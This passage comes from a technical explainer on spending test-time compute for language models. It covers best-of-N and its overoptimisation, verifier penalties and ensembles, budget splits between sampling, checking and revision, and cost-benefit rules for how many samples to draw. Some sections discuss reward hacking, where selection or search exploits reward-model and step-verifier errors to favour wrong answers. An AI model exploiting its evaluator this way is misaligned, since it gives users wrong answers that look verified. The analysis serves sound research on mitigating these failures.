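With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.01, this is a loss of 0.025. An error that is harmless on ordinary answers matters ten times as much when searching for an answer this rare. Best-of-N can come close to the best possible result only if N is well chosen and the generator meets a stricter condition on how likely it is to write good answers. Its results provably get worse once N passes a critical value.

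InferenceTimePessimism is an alternative to best-of-N that uses a penalty to limit how far selection can raise the probability of any answer. The penalty grows with the square of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its original one, so putting nearly all the weight on a few rare high scorers incurs a large penalty. The algorithm applies the penalty by accepting or rejecting sampled answers at random. For a given penalty strength, drawing more samples stops making the result worse after a certain point. In tests on GSM8K with a reward model called OASST, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall.

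That guarantee doesn't ensure high accuracy, because a method that changes nothing also never gets worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that this approach is too conservative in practice because it treats all unusual answers alike, including some that are unusual because they are better. Block worked on both papers, so the criticism doesn't come only from outsiders.

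Their own method, *caution*, lowers the score of each answer separately. It uses a second, small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers from the generator. The small network predicts well for familiar answers and badly for unfamiliar ones, so the size of its error serves as a warning:

adjusted score = reward score − λ × prediction error

The program returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training requires sample prompts but no labels. Checking an answer takes about as much compute as an ordinary reward-model check.

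Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K prompts, then tested it on GSM8K and two other benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and the OASST reward model. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward score only | Reward score with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
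| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly removed the decline, although accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak. At N = 512, selecting by the adjusted score was 9.6 points more accurate than selecting by the reward score alone, but the gap between their peaks was only 3.3 points. Most of the gap at 512 arose because ordinary best-of-N had lost accuracy by then. A smaller N would also have avoided that loss, with less compute.

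On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward score and returning the most familiar-looking answer worked best, so the reward model was doing more harm than good. The penalty reduced the harm, but a better reward model would have helped more. The result also depends on λ, and on GSM8K the penalty had to be weighted more heavily than the reward score before it prevented most of the decline. An otherwise similar version that predicted a random network's output instead of the reward model's activity was much less effective.

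Both methods assume that overrated answers are unusual. If a generator often makes the same mistake and the reward model scores it highly, neither method penalises it, because it is common. On a hard question, the right answer may be the unusual one, in which case they penalise it. GSM8K is therefore a favourable test, because the generator is usually right on it.

### Combining several verifiers

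An answer that one verifier overrates may get an ordinary score from another, so an ensemble averages the scores of several verifiers or, more cautiously, uses the lowest. If three verifiers each overrate 1% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three overrate only one wrong answer in a million. But if they all overrate the same 1%, the ensemble is no safer than one verifier and takes three times as much compute.

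In practice, verifiers' errors overlap a great deal, as they did among Iyengar's eight judges, so even a large ensemble would accept many wrong answers. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues discuss, says that ensembles ["mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking"]. Models from different developers, trained on different data, are more likely than copies of one model to make different mistakes. If the ensemble uses the lowest score, one verifier that underrates a right answer can keep that answer from being chosen.

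### Tuning N against true labels

The most direct remedy is to measure accuracy at different values of N on questions with known answers, then use the N with the highest accuracy. This requires no assumptions about the shape of the score distributions or about which answers look unusual. In Yu and colleagues' GSM8K results, stopping at the peak would have raised accuracy by nearly 8 points over N = 512, although they found the peak on the same questions they used for testing, which slightly overstates the gain. Iyengar tested a more elaborate method that also chooses the generator and the amount of checking. With a small labelled sample, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best available on new questions in every setting, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

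The labels have to come from a reliable source, such as known answers or careful human marking, because the reward model's score keeps rising after accuracy peaks. These labels can be expensive for essays and other open-ended answers. A single N may also be too large for the questions where wrong answers get the most extreme scores and too small for those where accuracy is still rising. The best N can change whenever a developer changes the generator or the reward model.

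## How should a fixed budget be divided between sampling, checking and longer reasoning?

Checking answers uses compute that could have produced more of them. If a model writes N answers of g tokens each, and a verifier checks each answer k times at v tokens per check, then

total tokens = N(g + kv)

Suppose an answer and a check each take 5,000 tokens. A budget of 80,000 tokens then allows 16 unchecked answers for a majority vote, 8 answers checked once each, 4 answers checked three times each, or a single line of reasoning 80,000 tokens long.

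The table compares the first three options on two invented questions, where every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer. The strict verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The lenient verifier accepts 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, the rates for the average judge in Iyengar's MATH-500 data. When an answer is checked three times, the majority verdict decides, and the checks' errors are independent.

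| Use of 80,000 tokens | Pass@1 60%, strict | Pass@1 60%, lenient | Pass@1 30%, strict | Pass@1 30%, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 answers, majority vote | 78.7% | 78.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 8 answers, checked once | 93.0% | 73.4% | 76.7% | 44.0% |
| 4 answers, checked three times | 95.6% | 74.2% | 72.9% | 44.7% |

The lenient verifier does worse than a vote on the easier question. On the harder one, even the lenient verifier does much better, because the vote nearly always returns the common wrong answer. Extra checks by the strict verifier help on the easier question but not on the harder one, where four samples include a right answer only 76% of the time. Real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes, so extra checks usually help less than they do here.

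### Voting against written checks

Some early studies compared voting and checking with the same number of answers and ignored the compute used by the checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted the compute for both answers and checks. Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B on 128 competition-mathematics problems, with up to 256 answers per problem and 32 checks per answer. They trained a second copy of the model to write the checks, and allowed each check twice as many tokens as an answer.

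With 32 checks per answer, the verifier needed only a quarter as many answers to match voting. But by the compute formula, those checks make each answer take 65 times as much compute. At equal compute, voting was better on small budgets. Checking needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The pattern was the same with other models and tests.

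| Model and test | Extra compute to match voting | Gain over voting's best | Extra compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Checking eventually beats voting as the budget grows because voting stops improving, which happened at about 128 answers in the main test. Checking helped most on the hardest problems, where it beat voting by up to 30% in relative terms. The trained Llama verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute of an untrained one for the same accuracy, so better verifiers could make checking worthwhile on smaller budgets. Checking needed the least extra compute to beat voting with QwQ-32B, the only model in the table trained to reason at length.

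Singhi and colleagues also estimated the best split for budgets large enough to make checking worthwhile. The best number of answers grew as C^0.57, where C is the total budget, and the best number of checks per answer grew as C^0.39. By these estimates, a budget ten times larger is best spent on about 3.7 times as many answers and 2.5 times as many checks of each. The exponents come from one small model on one dataset, though further experiments also favoured increasing answers faster than checks.

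### Cheap scores combined with a vote

A verifier that only outputs a score makes the kv term very small. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters and used it on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Scoring 32 answers took 2% as much computation as writing them. Having Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier, write one check of each answer took about 155% as much computation as writing the answers.

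They tried the scores in three ways. The first was ordinary best-of-N. The second was a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all samples that reach the same final answer. The third takes the average score for each final answer and subtracts a penalty for rarity:

adjusted score = average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of samples that reached that answer. With 32 samples, an answer that appears once loses 0.87 and one that appears nine times loses 0.17. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

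| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Majority vote of 32 | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Weighted vote of 32 | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Average score with rarity penalty | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-32 did worse than a plain vote on three of the four tests, but combining the vote with the same scores improved it on all four. The combination protects against a single overrated answer, because a wrong answer now needs both high scores and several samples to be chosen. On AIME 2025, it also did better than Heimdall's written checks up to a budget of about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the computation needed to generate 35 answers. Above that, two written checks per answer did better. Neither a plain vote nor either way of combining the scores works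 for essays.

When a task already comes with a way to check answers, the added cost of a judge is hard to justify. In Yang and colleagues' programming experiment, choosing answers by public tests was more accurate than using the model as a judge, and cost 12% to 49% less. In mathematics, with three answers per problem, judging gave 186 correct submissions out of 292 and voting gave 182. That difference could easily be due to chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less.

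### Many checks of many answers

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) drew 200 answers per question from Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the model check each one up to 50 times. Each check rewrote the answer as a formal argument and searched it for errors. If the top three answers had nearly equal scores but disagreed, the model compared each pair 100 times.

| Method | AIME 2024 (of 15) | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
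|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Majority vote of 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 answers, checked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |
| 200 answers, checked by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

The bottom row cost about $650 per question on AIME, where each check took about 13,000 tokens and the 200 × 50 checks used 130 million. Discarding weak answers after ten checks cut this to about $200, and using the smaller Flash model for checking brought it down to $12. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the Flash version costs about as much as a 500-answer vote, which makes it the fairest comparison in the table. It clearly beat the 1,000-answer vote on two tests and fell just short on the other two.

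Zhao and colleagues also found that a larger pool of answers can make checking easier. They kept the number of checks per answer fixed and looked only at questions where at least one answer was right. Accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew, even though the verifier had more wrong answers to reject. They call this implicit scaling and attribute it to how well the answers are written. A right answer may look doubtful because it skips a step or contains a harmless slip, but a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer with a clean argument, which the verifier can recognise.

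On one AIME problem, only one of 200 answers was right, and 124 gave the same wrong result. The verifier gave the right answer 0.98, the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.76 and the most common one 0.36. This is the opposite of overoptimisation, where a verifier gives its highest scores to wrong answers. Implicit scaling may not appear with such a verifier.

The pairwise comparisons raised the MATH score from 457 to 467 and, when they were needed, added only 300 calls to the 10,000 ordinary checks. Without them, the procedure would have done slightly worse than a vote. Repeating a check can achieve less. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a verifier choosing among eight programs was right 43% of the time with one check per program and 48% with eight, while a perfect verifier would have reached 54%.

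### Choosing the method by difficulty

The idea of adapting the method to the question owes much to Snell and colleagues, who first posted their work in 2024. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on competition mathematics and sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model got them right. For each level, they found the method that worked best at a given budget, then applied it to new questions.

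One study compared best-of-N with beam search, which scores partial solutions after each step and continues only the most promising ones. Beam search did better on fairly hard questions. On easy ones, its accuracy fell as the budget grew, probably because it exploited errors in the step verifier. Neither method made much progress on the hardest questions.

The other comparison was between independent attempts and a chain of revisions, using a model trained to revise. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. Choosing the best option for each difficulty level matched or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256.

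That saving doesn't include the computation used to estimate each question's difficulty. Snell and colleagues estimated it from 2,048 samples per question, far more than the budget they were trying to save. They acknowledged this and treated the result as a sign of what good allocation could achieve. A practical system needs to estimate difficulty with much less computation.

They also asked whether a small model with extra test-time compute could replace one about 14 times larger. A larger model costs more to train as well as more to run, so the answer depends on how much people will use it. If a model has M times as many parameters, and R is the ratio of tokens generated in use to tokens used in training, equal total compute lets the smaller model spend

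M + 1.5(M − 1)/R

times as much on each query. With M = 14, that is about 258 times as much for R = 0.08, but only 16 times as much for R = 11. The small model did well on easy and medium questions when R was low. The larger model won on hard questions and under heavy use. With revisions, the small model's result ranged from 28% better to 37% worse in relative terms.

A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reported that a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 if the method suited the generator, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Comparisons with current models are less favorable to small ones. Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 mathematics problems. It solved 46 with one attempt and 52 with three attempts and a judging stage, which cost $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in one attempt at $0.103.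 At DeepSeek's half-price rate, Flash's cost fell to $0.088, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone willing to accept more errors. On 160 tasks that involved operating apps, Opus completed 148 and Flash completed at most 82, regardless of how it used the extra compute.

### Parallel and sequential compute at equal cost

Snell and colleagues had to train a model specifically to revise its answers. Developers now train most leading models to reason at length, so a single answer already includes drafting, checking and correcting. Each sample therefore uses more compute than it did in 2024, and the budget can go towards drawing more of these long answers or continuing to work on one.

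Forcing a model to keep reasoning after it would normally stop can raise accuracy at first, but eventually lowers it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested this on three small reasoning models by adding "Wait" each time the model tried to stop, a method from *s1*. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Using the same 16,000 tokens for parallel attempts and a vote raised accuracy by about 10 points over normal reasoning.

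Revision has a better record, at least at equal token budgets. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared parallel voting with chains that build on earlier attempts, using five open models and three reasoning benchmarks. When both methods had the same number of tokens, the chains won in 95.6% of configurations. Gu and colleagues found that independent attempts do better, but they matched the number of solutions instead of tokens, and their revisions used fewer tokens, sometimes under 2,000 for reasoning.

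Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance give the most detailed comparison. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write programs, check them and revise them using its own criticism, then tested it on 456 hard programming problems. A single attempt per problem used about 60,000 tokens and solved 34%. At 160,000 tokens, revision solved 49%, compared with 45% for independent attempts ranked by the same verifier. With further revision, accuracy rose to 55% at about 500,000 tokens and then levelled off. Running 16 of these revision chains in parallel and choosing the best program raised accuracy to 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens per problem, about 15 times as many as a single chain.

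Revision probably worked so well partly because the model had been trained on this exact procedure. The model also had specific criticism to respond to, which an instruction to try again doesn't provide.

Sequential work has a clearer advantage when each step depends on the last. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on tasks they had to carry out correctly over many turns. Gemma 3 12B did worse with a vote among short answers than with written-out reasoning that used the same number of tokens. If a model can't do a step without working it out, most of the short answers will be wrong.

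Parallel sampling is also inefficient on very hard questions. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that once the easier problems are solved, each further one often needs exponentially more parallel compute, so progress has to come from more work on individual answers. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) instead adds the model's own responses to similar questions to the prompt before sampling again, which changes the distribution of answers.

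On this evidence, a sensible order is to let the model reason to its natural end, then revise while there is useful feedback, and add parallel chains when revision stops helping. Comparisons at equal token counts still slightly understate the computation long chains need, because standard attention compares each new token with all earlier ones. One chain of 80,000 tokens therefore takes more computation than 16 chains of 5,000.

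### More samples for harder questions

Giving every question the same number of samples wastes some on easy questions. With a perfect verifier, each new sample should go to the question where it adds the most expected gain, p(1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one sample is correct and N is the number of samples the question already has. For example, 16 samples could be split between two questions with p = 0.5 and p = 0.1. Giving each question eight samples produces an average success rate of 78.3%, while giving four to the easier question and twelve to the harder one produces 82.8%. A third question with p = 0.0001 should get none, because a sample would add almost nothing there.

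The program has to estimate p, or something like it, from a few early samples. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) first draws a few answers to each prompt and uses the reward model's scores to estimate how much further samples are likely to raise the best score. It then uses these estimates to divide the rest of the budget among the prompts. Across 12 pairs of generator and reward model, this beat equal allocation and remained competitive with equal allocations that had 20% more samples. Performance was measured by the reward model's score, so the method would also more quickly find answers that the reward model overrates.

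Disagreement between samples can also indicate whether to keep sampling. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) describes a small trained controller that keeps sampling when the answers vary and stops when a majority is clear. This saves compute on easy questions, but it also stops early when the samples agree on a wrong answer.

Some reported gains reflect a weak baseline more than better allocation. In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an adaptive method beat fixed best-of-N while using fewer than eight samples on average. But for one model on MATH, the accuracy of fixed best-of-N fell from 45.1% with one sample to 33.5% with three and 26.1% with five. Picking one of the five at random would have kept accuracy at about 45%, so the fixed method's selector did worse than chance. The adaptive method also chose its answers differently, which may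 explain much of its lead.

### Tokens and waiting time

Methods that use the same number of tokens can have very different waiting times. With enough hardware, all N answers can be generated at once, and then all the checks can run at once. The user then waits about as long as it takes to generate g + v tokens, regardless of N and k. In the opening example, a vote takes about as long as generating 5,000 tokens, either checked option about as long as 10,000, and the single long chain as long as 80,000.

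Hardware limits how far this goes. Montgomery and colleagues timed their 32-billion-parameter model on one H100, a data-centre chip:

| Answers drawn | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to write them | 273 | 288 | 448 | 1,434 | 5,514 |

Generating four answers took only 6% longer than generating one, because the chip had spare capacity. Beyond four answers, the wait grew nearly in proportion to N. Scoring 32 answers with the small verifier added 1.7 seconds, and having Heimdall check each one twice added 57 minutes.

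Short parallel answers can suit a user who is waiting, even if they use more tokens. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) combined best-of-N with answers that skipped the usual long reasoning, and matched the accuracy of one ordinary long answer in about a seventh of the time. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) proposes returning the first of N answers to finish and stopping the others, which saves both time and tokens. This relies on the observation that a reasoning model's unusually long answers are more often wrong, so it would work much less well for a model that fails by stopping too soon.

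### Training a model to imitate its own best-of-N answers

Best-of-N generates N answers for every query. A developer can instead train the model to produce the kind of answer that best-of-N would have chosen, which needs the extra samples only during training. *BOND* (2024) derives the distribution of best-of-N answers and trains the model to match it. With N = 16 and many possible answers, the best answer becomes 16 times as likely as before, while one of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

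Suppose a developer draws 16 answers to each of 10,000 training prompts, 160,000 in all. If the trained model then does as well with one answer as the old one did with 16, each later query needs 15 fewer answers. After about 10,700 queries, the developer has saved as many answers as it drew for training, though making up for the compute used in scoring and training takes more queries. Over millions of queries, the saving is very large.

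One round of training a model on its own best-of-N answers can make it at most as good as best-of-N sampling from the original model, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes an iterative version, in which each round's samples come from the model improved in the previous round. Each round also selects again for answers the verifier scores highly, so any answers it overrates become more common in the model's ordinary output.

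A developer who plans to keep using best-of-N should train the model for it, rather than train the model to imitate its best samples. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two approaches using Gemma 2B on competition mathematics. Training on the best of 16 samples improved the model's best-of-N accuracy, but reinforcement learning that took the selection step into account improved it more. Imitation pushes a model towards answers that already score well, while a model that gets several attempts benefits from trying different approaches.

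Written instructions can provide some of the benefit of long reasoning. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) found that turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini multiplied its output by 3.0 to 5.1 on four sets of agent tasks, and this extra output recurs on every task. In the proposed alternative, a coding agent reads the records of 35 to 50 past tasks and writes 40 to 130 lines of practical rules, which are added to the non-reasoning model's prompt. In a retail test, one recurring mistake had caused 94% of the observed tool errors, and a rule can prevent that kind of failure without further reasoning. Such rules are less likely to help with problems that share no common mistake.

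## When is a query worth the extra compute?

Another sample is worth buying as long as the accuracy it adds, multiplied by the value of a right answer, exceeds its price:

[accuracy(N + 1) − accuracy(N)] × V > c

Here V is what a right answer is worth to the user, and c is the cost of drawing and checking one sample.

Take the question used above to explain the accuracy ceiling, with a pass@1 of 30% and a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Sample N + 1 matters only if the verifier has rejected the first N, which happens with probability 0.66^N, and then accepts the new one, which happens with probability 0.34. In that case, an answer that is right 79.4% of the time replaces one that is right 4.5% of the time. The gain is therefore 0.34 × 0.749 × 0.66^N, or 0.2545 × 0.66^N. At five cents a sample, the rule gives these results:

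| Value of a right answer | Best N | Accuracy | Cost of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4 | 65.2% | $0.20 |
| $10 | 10 | 78.2% | $0.50 |
| $100 | 15 | 79.3% | $0.75 |
| $1,000 | 21 | 79.4% | $1.05 |

If a right answer is worth less than about 30 cents, even a second sample costs more than it is worth. Above that, the best N grows with the logarithm of the answer's value, so each tenfold increase in value justifies only five or six more samples. A user who misjudges the value by a factor of ten therefore loses little.

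Five cents is a realistic price for one answer. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so a 5,000-token answer cost five cents, ignoring the prompt. An answer of the same length cost 25 cents on GPT-6 Astra and a quarter of a cent on GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $40 per million output tokens, or 20 cents per answer, and twice that for a faster mode. OpenAI takes 40% off some background requests if users accept an eight-hour completion window. In the example, that discount would justify only about one more sample.

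The best N grows with the logarithm of the answer's value, V, for a single question whose pass@1 is known. A program that can't tell hard questions from easy ones should draw more samples. On the invented benchmark above where difficulty varies, failures fall roughly as N^−0.5, so the gain from one more sample falls as N^−1.5 and the best N grows as V^(2/3). With a perfect verifier and samples at five cents each, the best N is 4 for answers worth $1, about 90 at $100 and about 430 at $1,000. Most of those samples go to questions that the first few would have solved, so it makes sense to check answers as they arrive.

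*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats that approach as a version of the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A player pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps the best prize found. If the distribution of prizes is known, the best policy is to stop as soon as a prize reaches a threshold τ, set so that the expected improvement from one more box equals its cost:

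average of max(v − τ, 0) = c

In the example with V = $1, an accepted answer is worth 79.4 cents on average, which is more than τ (64.7 cents), so the program should stop at the first accepted answer. It then draws 2.9 samples on average and earns 64.7 cents per query after costs, compared with 45.2 cents for best-of-4. Because the odds are known, the tenth draw is as promising as the first, and a run of rejections never changes the decision. In the more realistic case studied in the paper, the program has to learn the distribution from the samples, so repeated failure is a reason to give up.

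### Spending on the verifier instead

If a right answer is worth $1,000, all the samples after the 21st would together add about 12 cents of value. Halving the verifier's false-positive rate from 10% to 5% would raise the maximum accuracy from 79.4% to 88.5%, which is worth about $91 per query. A better verifier that cost $100,000 to build would pay for itself after about 1,100 such queries.

Doubling the generator's odds of a right answer raises the ceiling as much as halving the verifier's false-positive rate. In the example, doubling the odds means raising pass@1 from 30% to 46%. Which improvement is easier depends on the task, but for a valuable query either one is worth far more than a larger N.

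### When a wrong answer does harm

The rule so far treats a wrong answer as worthless, but many wrong answers are worse than that. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer, and suppose that the program may also return nothing, which earns and costs nothing. An accepted answer is worth returning if

0.794 × V > 0.206 × L

so L must be less than about 3.9 times V. The number of samples doesn't appear in this condition. If an error costs more than that, no N justifies answering without a further check.

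Returning an answer that the verifier has rejected makes sense only if L is less than about a twentieth of V, so for most purposes the program should abstain when no answer passes. The table shows the best N for a program that abstains in this case, when a right answer is worth $100 and a sample costs five cents.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Best N | Average value per query, after costs |
|---|---|---|
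| $100 | 15 | $57.96 |
| $200 | 14 | $37.42 |
| $300 | 12 | $16.93 |
| $380 | 6 | $0.78 |
| Over $386 | 0 | $0 |

As errors become more harmful, the best N barely changes until they are almost too harmful to risk, then drops to zero. Stroebl and colleagues found the same drop in their programming tests. They point out that in security-sensitive software, where a bug may let an attacker in, the harm from an error can be many times the benefit of correct code.

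A further check can make such queries worthwhile again. Suppose a right answer earns $100 and a wrong one costs $1,000. Returning every accepted answer would lose an average of $126 per answer. If a person can reliably check each accepted answer for $20, and the program discards the wrong ones, the average becomes a gain of about $59 before the cost of sampling. A second automatic verifier with the same error rates would raise the share of right answers to 97.2%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first verifier's. The judges in Iyengar's tests often made the same mistakes.

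Answers that pass only after many failures are more often wrong, as the experts' rechecks in *Mining or Synthesis?* showed. If a verifier accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones, and one sample in 50 passes, about half of the passing answers are wrong. A program that keeps sampling until an answer passes should therefore require stronger evidence after many failures.

### Why difficulty alone is a poor guide

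Spending more on harder questions makes sense up to a point. In the table, the verifier is the same as before, a right answer is worth $10, each sample costs five cents, and errors carry no penalty.

| Pass@1 | Best N | Accuracy at best N | Net benefit over one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | – | – |
| 1% | 6 | 4.2% | $0.07 |
| 5% | 15 | 28.9% | $1.69 |
| 30% | 10 | 78.2% | $4.37 |
| 70% | 5 | 95.1% | $2.31 |
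| 95% | 3 | 99.3% | $0.33 |
| 99% | 2 | 99.8% | $0.03 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 99.9% | $0 |

Extra samples help most on questions of medium difficulty. On very easy questions there is almost nothing left to gain, and on nearly hopeless ones the extra samples mostly fail. At a pass@1 of 0.1%, even the first sample loses money, since it costs five cents and earns one cent on average. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts make hard questions even less worthwhile. At a pass@1 of 1%, an accepted answer is right only 8% of the time, so it isn't worth returning if an error costs more than about a tenth of what a right answer earns.

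A question's difficulty is also unrelated to how much its answer matters. A second sample costs five cents. On the 99% question, it adds only 0.8 points of accuracy, but if a right answer is worth $10,000, that gain is worth $79. On the 30% question, it adds 16.8 points, but if a right answer is worth only 20 cents, that gain is worth less than the sample costs.

### The cost of one right answer

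The rule needs a value for V, which is often hard to state. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a measure that does without it:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance that the attempt succeeds

Cost-of-pass is the average amount spent to get one right answer by trying repeatedly. A model that costs five cents per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 16.7 cents. Erol and colleagues also estimated what a qualified person would charge for each problem, and counted the cheaper of the two options. The table gives the lowest average cost per problem for three kinds of model, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

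| Task | Lightweight model | Large model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.0011 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

Reasoning models, which use more sequential compute, were the cheapest option on competition mathematics despite their higher price per token, but they were a waste of money on basic arithmetic.

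Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting with three or four samples didn't lower the cost-of-pass on any of six datasets. They read this as evidence that such techniques rarely justify their cost, but the result follows from arithmetic. N independent samples cost N times as much as one, and the chance that at least one of them is right is at most N times pass@1. So no method of choosing among them, even best-of-N with a perfect verifier, can lower the cost-of-pass of a single question. Techniques that change the attempt itself can lower it. For example, asking the model to estimate a token budget and then keep to it cut the cost by half on GPQA Diamond and by two-thirds on GSM8K.

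Cost-of-pass favours single attempts because it assumes that someone can recognise a right answer at no cost. With a pass@1 of 30%, a user pays for an average of 2.3 wrong answers for every right one, and without a verifier has no way to tell them apart. Cost-of-pass is a good way to choose between models when checking costs little, but it can't be used to decide how many samples to draw.

### Paying at use or in training

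A developer can improve answers by training a better model or by using more compute when the model answers a query (test-time compute). Training uses compute once and improves every answer, even where nobody needed the improvement, whereas a developer can reserve extra test-time compute for the few queries where a better answer matters.

Suppose a company answers 100 million queries a year, and an extra $100 of compute is worth buying for one in 10,000 of them. That costs $1 million a year. A $50 million training run that brought the same improvement would take 50 years to pay for itself. But if the extra compute were worth buying for every query, it would cost $10 billion a year, and the training run would pay for itself in about two days. Paying for extra compute per query also suits customers who can't train a model, and it lets them decide whether to spend more after seeing the question.

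The main drawback of test-time compute is that every query needs it again. This matters less when the answer can be saved and reused, as with a proof. The generator and verifier also limit the accuracy that test-time compute can reach, whereas training can improve both.

A third option is to wait for the cost to fall. According to Erol and colleagues, the cost of a right answer halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024 between May 2024 and February 2025, as new models came out. If the slower rate continued, a query that costs $10,000 today would cost about $3,100 in a year. That decline isn't guaranteed, but it is a reason not to pay now for the last few points of accuracy on a question with no deadline.

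### Queries that cost thousands of dollars

In December 2024, OpenAI had a preview of its reasoning model o3 tested on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results on 100 private puzzles. With six samples per puzzle, the model solved 75.7% at a cost of $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it solved 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. The second run solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000. That is roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved, while a person would have charged about $5. The test was meant to show what the model could do, and the extra samples would not have been worth buying just to get the puzzles solved.

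OpenAI didn't disclose how it chose among the samples, so this may not have been best-of-N with a learned verifier. ARC Prize guessed that some kind of evaluator model was involved. The dollar figures are estimates based on the price of o3-pro, a later model. At GPT-6 Sol's price per token, the 57 million tokens used on each puzzle in the larger run would cost $570.

Spending on this scale makes more sense when a proof checker verifies the answers, because the ceiling is then close to 100% and wrong answers do almost no harm. Costs still vary widely. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written in Lean, *Eureka* (2026) reports an average cost of 17 cents per problem, including all failed attempts. The reported cost is the same for a system from NEAR AI, and ranges from $3.52 to $74 for the other systems that solve at least 99% of the problems.

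Research problems cost far more. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 353 formal statements of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the 344 failures. If every search had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success.

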